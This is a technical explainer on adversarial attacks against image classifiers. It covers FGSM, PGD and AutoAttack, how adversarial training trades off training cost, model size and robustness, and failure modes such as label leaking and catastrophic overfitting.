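# Fast gradient sign adversarial training and GAN-based defences: cost, model complexity and robustness

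## Adversarial attacks, and the three costs of a defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard target is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class. A person still sees a panda or a handwritten 7 in the changed picture, but the classifier gives a different answer.

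Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that an image altered to fool one network often fools another that learned from different data, and that the alterations were very different from ordinary noise. On small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset, 784 pixels each), random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified. After more than a decade of further attacks and defences, the weakness still seems common, judging by the title of a recent paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

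Defences differ widely in how much computation they need. The least demanding well-known defence trains the classifier on adversarial examples that each take a single gradient computation to make. More demanding defences add a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other, either to clean each input before classification or to produce harder training examples. A defence that appears strong against one attack can be nearly useless against another, so some terms need defining before the defences can be compared.

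### Norms and the budget

"Slightly" needs a number. Write x for the original image, x′ for the changed one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Two ways of measuring δ dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, so it can stay small when many pixels each change slightly. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm an attacker may use. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines x′ as an adversarial example if the model classifies x correctly and x′ incorrectly, x′ lies within ε of x, and x′ is still a valid image.

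A value of ε can be interpreted only with its norm and pixel scale. An ℓ∞ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on a 784-pixel image allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human vision exactly. Researchers use these norms because they are simple and because earlier work used them.

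Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model gets right without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack with a stated budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

### One gradient step, worked on a linear model

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's output for x gets further from the true label y. An attacker can use the same machinery in the other direction, holding the weights still and adjusting the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the quickest way of doing this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

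x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes it in one call. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, however small its influence. This makes sense under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel separately.

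A linear model shows why so small a change can do so much. Suppose a model scores an MNIST image with a weighted sum w·x over n = 784 pixels, and the weights have an average absolute size of m = 0.02. An attacker who wants a lower score sets δ = −ε · sign(w). Each pixel then pulls the score down by ε|wᵢ|, and with ε = 0.1 the total shift is

ε · m · n = 0.1 × 0.02 × 784 ≈ 1.57,

though no pixel has moved by more than 0.1. In logistic regression, which turns such a score into a probability, a shift of 1.57 takes a prediction made with 80% confidence down to about 45%, and it overturns anything below about 83%. (Real digits would shift somewhat less, since a pixel already at 0 cannot get darker.) Random noise does far worse for the same budget. If every weight has size 0.02 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the pushes mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.06. The aligned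 shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the random one only with its square root.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method is only approximate for deep networks, but it was still effective. At the same ε, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples made from MNIST. At ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of those made from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

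They took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts some doubt on that explanation, reporting significantly more non-linearity along FGSM directions than along random ones. But Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score rose almost linearly between an image and their adversarial version of it. The two findings may be compatible, since a path made of many short linear pieces can still run nearly straight. Either way, a single-step attack works only as well as the linear approximation behind it, and the other attacks are mostly ways of relying less on that approximation.

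### Stronger attacks

**Randomised FGSM**, also written RAND+FGSM or R+FGSM, comes from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The attacker spends part of the budget, α < ε, on a random step, and the rest on a gradient step from wherever that lands:

x° = x + α · sign(N(0, I)),  x′ = x° + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x°, y)),

where N(0, I) is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers. It still needs only one gradient, but takes it a little way off from x, where the slope may be a better guide to the wider loss surface.

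**The basic iterative method** repeats FGSM in small steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from x₀ = x and apply

xₖ₊₁ = Clip_ε(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₖ, y))),

where Clip_ε pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. They moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 at a time. For ε = 16 their rule gives 20 steps, so 20 gradient computations where FGSM needs one.

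**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** is the general form, and the attack that later work uses most. The version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₖ, y))),

where Π projects a point back to the nearest allowed one. Under ℓ∞ that is just clipping, and the main difference from the basic iterative method is that PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, often several times over. Under ℓ2 the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it has grown too long. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better.

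**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, rather than working within a fixed budget. For a two-class linear model f(x) = w·x + b, this is the shortest step to the decision boundary, δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂². For a network, the attacker repeatedly takes this step on a linear approximation until the label changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, the resulting perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's, but took 1.1 seconds per image to compute, compared with 0.18 for FGSM.

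**The Carlini-Wagner attack** also looks for a small perturbation, but by a much longer optimisation. Its ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),  with  f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ).

Here Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, t is the wrong class that the attacker is aiming for, and κ sets the margin by which t's score has to exceed every other class's score. The constant c balances the size of the perturbation against its success, and the attacker finds it by binary search. When Carlini and Wagner compared different choices of f, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

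**AutoAttack** is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled because PGD had proved less reliable than its reputation suggested. PGD can stall if its step size is badly chosen, or if it uses the usual cross-entropy loss on an extremely confident model, because the gradient then rounds to zero. Two of the four attacks are therefore PGD variants that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for minimal perturbations. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

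Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench was using AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. A good AutoAttack score is better evidence of robustness than a good PGD score, but it is not proof.

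### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has only partial information, typically the model's outputs for queries. Black-box attackers usually train a substitute model, generate adversarial examples against it, and use those examples on the real target, a method called transfer. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) gave their simulated attacker 150 real images to start from, plus synthetic images that the target model labelled.

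Transferred attacks usually succeed less often than white-box ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that a one-step attack on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, produced a 69.6% error rate when computed with that model's own gradients and 43.8% when computed on its successor, Inception v4. A defence that does *worse* against transferred examples than against white-box ones is therefore suspect. Its gradients may not help attackers find adversarial examples that still exist, a failure known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

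An adaptive attacker knows the defence in full and designs the attack around it. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because someone with every weight can still run a standard attack that the defence happens to disrupt. For example, some defences pick one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. Ordinary PGD then has no single gradient to follow, so an obvious adaptation is to average the loss over the classifiers. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows that even this attack was too weak, and that such ensembles were more vulnerable to a better-designed attack than their developers had claimed. Attacks can therefore be more or less adaptive, which matters a good deal for GAN defences because their extra networks give an attacker more to work around.

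### The GAN objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a way of producing new data that resembles a training set. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real data. The two train on one objective, which D pushes up and G pushes down:

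min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real images x and the second over random vectors z. In practice the updates alternate, with one or more steps for D and then one for G. In the ideal case the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the real data exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than return ½ for everything.

In practice, if G trains for too long relative to D, it can map many different z to the same image and lose the variety of the data. Samangouei and colleagues chose the Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably. It removes the logarithms from the objective and uses the difference between D's average output on real images and on generated ones. D is trained to increase this difference and G to reduce it.

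In writing on GANs, "adversarial training" can mean this contest between two networks, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. In work on defences, however, it means training a classifier on adversarial examples, which does not require a GAN.

### Three costs

A defence can have at least three kinds of cost, and a high cost of one kind doesn't imply any cost of another. People describe defences as "heavy" or "expensive" without saying which kind they mean.

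The first is computation during training. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem of its own,

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The weights keep changing, so the attack has to run afresh on every batch. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch. An FGSM attack adds roughly one more of each, and a PGD attack with K steps adds K, so ten-step training costs about eleven times as much as ordinary training and FGSM training about twice. A GAN defence has to train a generator and a discriminator, although a purifier (a generative model that removes perturbations before classification) may need training only once and can then serve several classifiers.

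The second cost is the size and structure of the deployed model, meaning everything an operator has to store and run to get a prediction. Operators can discard attack code and discriminators after training, but they have to keep a purifier's generator. Adversarial training adds no component to the model, but it may give the designer a reason to choose a bigger one, because Mądry and colleagues found that networks need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

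The third is computation for each prediction. An ordinary classifier makes one forward pass, however much computation its training took. Defense-GAN, the purifier of Samangouei and colleagues, first searches for the generator output closest to the incoming image, using L gradient steps from each of R random starting points. With L = 100 and R = 10, that would take a thousand forward and backward passes through the generator before the classifier runs. The search is repeated for every input, whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

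A GAN that only supplies training examples can take a lot of compute to build but add none at prediction time, while a purifier can leave the classifier's training unchanged but slow down every prediction. Choosing between them requires working out how much robust accuracy each defence gains for what it adds to each of the three costs. A higher robust accuracy figure is not enough on its own, especially if the two defences were tested against different attacks or budgets.

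## How FGSM adversarial training works, and why the model stays the same size

FGSM adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop. Before each weight update, the training code perturbs the current batch of images against the network's current weights, and the network then learns from the result. Write J(x) for the loss L(θ, x, y) on a batch x with labels y. One training step goes like this:

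1. The network classifies the batch, and the code computes J(x).
2. Backpropagation carries the gradient back to the pixels, which gives ∇ₓJ(x). The weights do not move yet.
3. The code builds a perturbed batch, x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x)), and keeps the original labels.
4. The network classifies x_adv, which gives J(x_adv).
5. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, and the optimiser updates them.

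The code then discards x_adv and generates new adversarial examples for the next batch. If a developer generated the examples once and reused them, the network would learn to resist attacks on its old weights.

The optimiser treats x_adv as fixed data. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so no useful gradient flows back through step 3, and the update does not account for how the attack will change in response. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations that gradients can flow through, such as small rotations of the input, but these regularised the network much less.

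### The mixed loss

The training loss in step 5 is a weighted average of the loss on clean images and the loss on perturbed ones:

αJ(x) + (1 − α)J(x_adv).

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training. Setting α = 0 trains on adversarial examples alone, the version Mądry and colleagues describe. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 in all their experiments, because this first guess worked well enough that they did not look for a better one. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still gives 0.5 as the usual value.

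It is easier to see what α does after rearranging the formula:

J(x) + (1 − α)[J(x_adv) − J(x)].

The term in brackets is the extra loss that the attack causes. With α = 0.5, the training loss is the full loss on the clean inputs plus half of this extra loss.

Logistic regression shows what this pressure does to the weights. Let the label y be −1 or 1, so that the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. FGSM lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the adversarial loss becomes

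J(x_adv) = log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

In the earlier 784-pixel example, the attack reduces every margin by 1.57. Training can lower the resulting loss by raising the margins, or by shrinking weights on pixels that reduce the margin under attack more than they help classification. Once the margins comfortably exceed this reduction, the loss is close to zero and training changes the weights little. Ordinary ℓ1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss itself, so it keeps pushing the weights towards zero however large the margins are. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left an MNIST network stuck above 5% training error, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

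Adversarial training cut the deep MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise barely changed the error, which was 86.2% when ε was added or subtracted at random at each pixel and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from the same range. The gain therefore came from the perturbation's direction, not its size. However, PGD can still defeat a network trained this way.

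### Counting the passes

Training on a batch with T attack steps takes about T + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training, by the pass count given earlier. That is 2 times for FGSM and 11 times for ten-step PGD. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the same count in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* and treat it as a minimum for the whole training run, since a harder problem may also need more passes through the data. *Make Some Noise* (2022) counts FGSM training in the same way and leaves out clipping and random steps as negligible.

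With the mixed loss, the factor of 2 depends on the implementation. If the backward pass in step 2 collects the weight gradients of J(x) along with the pixel gradients, the clean half of the loss needs no extra pass. Code that builds x_adv first and then runs both the clean and the perturbed batch from scratch needs three passes.

Measured ratios also differ from T + 1 because backward passes do not all cost the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, explain the accounting. Call a forward pass one unit. A full backward pass costs about two, since it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the signals between layers. An attack needs no weight gradients, so its backward pass costs only about one. Ordinary training then comes to 3 units per batch and each attack step adds 2, which gives

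(2T + 3) / 3,

or about 1.7 times ordinary training for FGSM and 7.7 times for ten-step PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues' own ten-step loop cost 27 units, or nine times. The extra 4 units came from TRADES, a training loss that compares the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images and therefore has to process both.

The added training time also depends on hardware. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that one-step adversarial training took about twice as long as standard training on two GPUs but about the same time on eight, perhaps because overheads that the attack does not increase took up more of the total. Slow convergence adds to the training time, and *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that adversarial training takes close to 100 times as long as ordinary training in some cases.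 *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses a single backward pass to compute both the weight update and the next perturbation. The method trains on each batch m times in a row and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor, so it adds almost no training time.

Extra attack steps add training time but hardly any memory, because they run one after another. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 architecture with more than twenty methods. Peak GPU memory on CIFAR-10 was 1.39 GB for FGSM training and 1.30 GB for PGD training.

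### What the operator has to run

The deployed model does none of this computation. The logistic regression above has 784 weights and a bias both before and after adversarial training, and only their values change. It still classifies an image by computing one weighted sum. A deep network's architecture also stays fixed during training, including the number of layers, the number of filters and the shape of every weight matrix. The saved file is therefore the same size, and a prediction takes the same number of multiplications.

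Adversarial training can change the values of the weights considerably. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the weights of their adversarially trained network were much more localised and easier to interpret than those of the ordinary one.

But they had also enlarged that network from 240 units per layer to 1,600, which multiplies the number of weights between two such layers by about 44. With ordinary training, the larger network did slightly worse on clean digits than the original (1.14% error against 0.94%), so adversarial training was the only reason to use it. Adversarial training does not change a model's size, but the original size may not be enough.

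### Does a robust model need more capacity?

FGSM adversarial training leaves a model's complexity unchanged if complexity means parameters, layers or prediction time, but the function the network has to learn may become more complex. Mądry and colleagues give a geometric argument. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of training points. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each point becomes a small square (a cube, in higher dimensions), and every position in it should get the same label. The original line may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that goes around all of them has to bend more. A network's capacity is roughly how complicated a boundary it can fit.

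They tested this on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, by starting with a tiny convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. As the networks grew, the loss on the adversarial examples they trained on fell. A much larger network, with 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units, reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried.

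On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the loss again fell as capacity rose, this time from a standard ResNet to one ten times as wide. After seven-step PGD training, the wide network had 87.3% clean accuracy, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The wide network takes far more memory and computation to deploy, since a convolution between two layers that are both ten times wider has a hundred times as many weights. Widening the network did not fix FGSM training, which still gave no robustness to PGD at large ε.

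Later work weakens the case for width. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within the budget. They trained 34-layer networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Wider networks had better clean accuracy but were less stable under perturbation, and a network widened fivefold had slightly higher robust accuracy than one widened tenfold. They propose putting more weight on the attack term as the network gets wider, which would mean a smaller α in the mixed loss.

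Bartoldson and colleagues found that a leading CIFAR-10 model was too large for its training budget. With the same training compute but more data, a 79-million-parameter network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a percentage point higher than the 267-million-parameter model it replaced. They estimate that a model half the size of a well-chosen one would need only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. I take this to mean that robust training fails below some minimum capacity, but that above it more data can often make up for having fewer parameters.

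### The medical-imaging result

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, seem to find the opposite. They trained a five-layer convolutional network and ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. With ordinary training all five had similar clean accuracy, around 95% to 97%, but the five-layer network resisted attack far better. They then put the ResNets through PGD training, and the pattern changed:

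| Accuracy under PGD (%) | X-ray, undefended, ε = 1 | X-ray, PGD-trained, ε = 10 | Retina, undefended, ε = 2 | Retina, PGD-trained, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4 | – | 78.4 | – |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1 | 82.1 | 55.9 | 47.3 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1 | 74.1 | 35.2 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4 | 73.0 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 61.1 | 36.1 | 68.0 |

The budgets appear to be on the 0-to-255 scale. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budgets in the undefended columns because they gave the widest gap between the best and worst networks, so those columns show the effect at its largest.

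Most of the apparent conflict with Mądry and colleagues comes from treating undefended and adversarially trained networks as the same case. An undefended network has not been trained to resist attack, so any robustness it has is a side effect of how it fits clean data. A larger network has more freedom to rely on faint patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Mądry and colleagues' main claim is about networks trained against a strong attack, where capacity limits how well they can fit the harder decision boundary. A small network can therefore easily be the better choice when there is no defence, yet be too small for adversarial training.

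The capacity a model needs also depends on the task. On chest X-rays, which have two classes (pneumonia and normal), ResNet-8 was still the most robust ResNet after PGD training. It was also the best on skin lesions, another two-class problem, with 82.4% against 74.9% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 did best on the retinal scans, which have four classes.

"Complexity" also means different things in the two studies. Mądry and colleagues changed the width of their networks, while Rodriguez and colleagues mostly changed the depth and ranked the networks by architecture. Their five-layer network counts as the least complex, but its large 7 × 7 filters give it about 8.5 million convolutional weights. A much deeper ResNet with 3 × 3 filters can have fewer. So the result is not good evidence that fewer parameters make a model robust.

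Mądry and colleagues also reported that extra capacity helped *undefended* networks against one-step attacks, which seems to conflict with the X-ray figures. Differences in the data or the attacks may explain this. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks of relative width 1 and 16 under an ℓ2 PGD attack, and the wider one seemed 10.14 percentage points more robust. After corrections for cases where the attack had stalled, mainly because the loss was practically zero, the gap was 0.41 points. The error was smaller with other attacks, but at least some of the apparent benefit of width in early experiments probably came from attacks failing.

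### The price in clean accuracy

Making a network of fixed size more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. MNIST is an exception, where Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training reduced clean error from 0.94% to 0.84% in the original network and to an average of 0.78% in the enlarged one. On harder data, clean accuracy drops substantially. Zou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 normally and then with PGD examples, and clean accuracy fell from 93.49% to 81.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.01% to 58.59% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 46.63% on CIFAR-10 and 20.85% on CIFAR-100.

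A model can recover some of the lost accuracy without getting bigger. Zou and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on the output probabilities of a deeper, adversarially trained network, which they could discard afterwards. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy to 83.56% and AutoAttack accuracy to 47.75%. Far more data and compute reduce the loss of accuracy further. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

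Pan and Yao found that FGSM training gave lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than PGD training, 69.17% compared with 85.35%, with the same architecture and training schedule. This is surprising because FGSM examples are weaker, so one might expect them to reduce clean accuracy less. Part of the gap may come from choosing the final model by its accuracy against PGD on held-out images. For FGSM training, the best checkpoint by that measure may well be an early one, from before the model's robustness collapsed and before it had finished learning the clean task.

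That explanation is probably incomplete, because plain FGSM training did even worse on other data in *SORA* (2026), which proposes a repaired single-step method. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy on PathMNIST (medical images) was 36.54% with plain FGSM training and 84.88% with the repaired method. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 15.98% and 57.26%. Plain FGSM training also left the model with almost no robustness, with AutoAttack accuracy of 0.42% on PathMNIST and zero on the ImageNet subset.

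## Why training on one-step attacks can fail against stronger ones

FGSM treats the loss around an image as linear and takes the largest step the budget allows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this step is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant within the budget. A constant direction is enough, which is why FGSM is exact for logistic regression. In a deep network the direction can change, so a full step may produce a harmless perturbation.

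### One step on a curved loss

Take a single pixel with a budget of 1, and suppose that a perturbation δ gives the loss

L(δ) = 1 + sin(πδ),  −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is π, so FGSM takes a full step up to δ = 1. If the slope stayed constant, the loss there would be 1 + π ≈ 4.14, but it is actually 1 + sin π = 1, the same as for the clean image. The worst perturbation is δ = 0.5, where the loss is 2, and FGSM steps past it. PGD with steps of 0.2 moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The slope is negative at 0.6, so PGD then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, where the loss is 1.95.

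Training changes the loss surface, which makes a weak attack a bigger problem than it would be on a fixed surface. Suppose the loss starts as the straight line 1 + δ. FGSM then finds the true maximum, a loss of 2 at δ = 1. Training can reduce the loss that FGSM finds from 2 to 1 by flattening the loss to 1 everywhere, which makes the model robust. It can also do so by bending the loss into the sine curve above, which leaves the worst-case loss at 2. The training loss is the same in both cases, and adding the clean half of the mixed loss does not help, because both curves also equal 1 at δ = 0.

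Every curve 1 + a·sin(πδ) with a between 0 and 1 has a training loss of 1 but a worst-case loss of 1 + a. Gradient descent on the training loss therefore does not favour smaller values of a.

The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so one-step training is safer with small budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training did about as well as ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 for ε up to 6/255, and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) up to 4/255. Mądry and colleagues likewise call FGSM a reasonable attack to train against when ε is small, because its examples are then close to PGD's.

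### FGSM-trained networks under PGD

At ε = 8/255 the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues came out very differently. They trained both the standard and the wide ResNet in three ways:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard width, FGSM training | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard width, PGD training | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
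| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM training | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained wide network was 39 percentage points more accurate than the next best wide network. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy fell to 0%, slightly below that of the network with no defence. Randomised FGSM did not expose this weakness either, as accuracy was still 95.0%.

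Transferred attacks did expose the weakness. FGSM examples made on an ordinarily trained wide network reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%, well below its accuracy under FGSM with its own gradients. This gap is a sign of gradient masking. PGD examples made on a second FGSM-trained network, with the same architecture but different starting weights, reduced the first network's accuracy to 0.0%. The two networks were trained independently but shared weak points, so chance in one training run does not explain them.

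Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had found the same failure on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3 on one-step examples that push each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the trained network had about 74% accuracy against that attack and 1.5% against a version that repeats it in small steps. Without adversarial training, accuracy against the repeated attack was 0.7%. They also tried training on the repeated attack, got no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. The PGD-trained rows in the table show that multi-step training can work, at least on CIFAR-10.

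### Label leaking

Both FGSM-trained networks in the table were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, though an attack should not improve accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues also saw this effect, which they called label leaking, on ImageNet, where a network trained on FGSM examples had 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% under FGSM at ε = 8.

FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the pattern of plus and minus signs it adds to an image depends on that label. The single step also changes the image in a simple, predictable way. Kurakin and colleagues think the network learns to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. By their definition, an example leaks its label if the network classifies it correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when the attack does not.

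When they trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label, the effect disappeared. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack at ε = 8. The effect also disappeared with attacks that take repeated small steps, presumably because their output is less predictable. They also checked the MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' original FGSM work and found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed. They advise against measuring robustness with any one-step attack that uses the true label.

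*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), however, reports higher accuracy under attack than on clean images even when the attack did not use true labels, and suggests that the one-step direction can lower the loss. The sine example shows how that could happen. If the curve bends a little faster, as 1 + sin(1.5πδ), FGSM still steps from δ = 0 to δ = 1, but the loss there is 0, lower than the clean image's loss of 1. The maximum of 2 is still within the budget, at δ = ⅓. High accuracy under FGSM therefore does not prove that the network is inferring labels from the perturbation, since a sufficiently curved loss would also produce it.

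### Catastrophic overfitting

During training, FGSM often works well at first, but then accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, typically within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is Better than Free*. The network has overfitted to the attack, so accuracy under PGD collapses even on the training images, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model does well on its training data and badly on new data.

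Their plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. When they stopped training before robust accuracy collapsed, clean accuracy was 71.14% and accuracy under the same attack was 38.86%. This makes it more plausible that Pan and Yao reported a clean accuracy of only 69.17% for FGSM training because they chose an early checkpoint.

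Andriushchenko and Flammarion tied the collapse to the loss surface. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

E[cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))].

Gradient alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear and is near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. For the sine curve 1 + sin(πδ) it is exactly 0, because the slope keeps its original sign on half of the interval and reverses it on the other half. Around epoch 23 of training the ResNet-18, PGD accuracy collapsed from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7% and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the one-step FGSM attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step PGD attack, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

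FGSM training starts well partly because randomly initialised networks are fairly linear at this scale. The ResNet-18 began with a gradient alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prove that for a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches.

The collapse can occur even in a one-layer network with only four filters, which is small enough to inspect. In that network, one filter had become a kind of edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. A little noise was enough to switch many of that filter's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero brought gradient alignment from 0.08 back up to 0.71. In deep networks, the collapse could not be traced to individual filters.

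*SORA* shows the curved loss more directly. It varies the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255. Accuracy is high at 6/255 but drops sharply at 2/255, even though the perturbation is smaller. It also drops at −6/255, where the step should make the image easier to classify. Neither drop would happen if the loss were linear.

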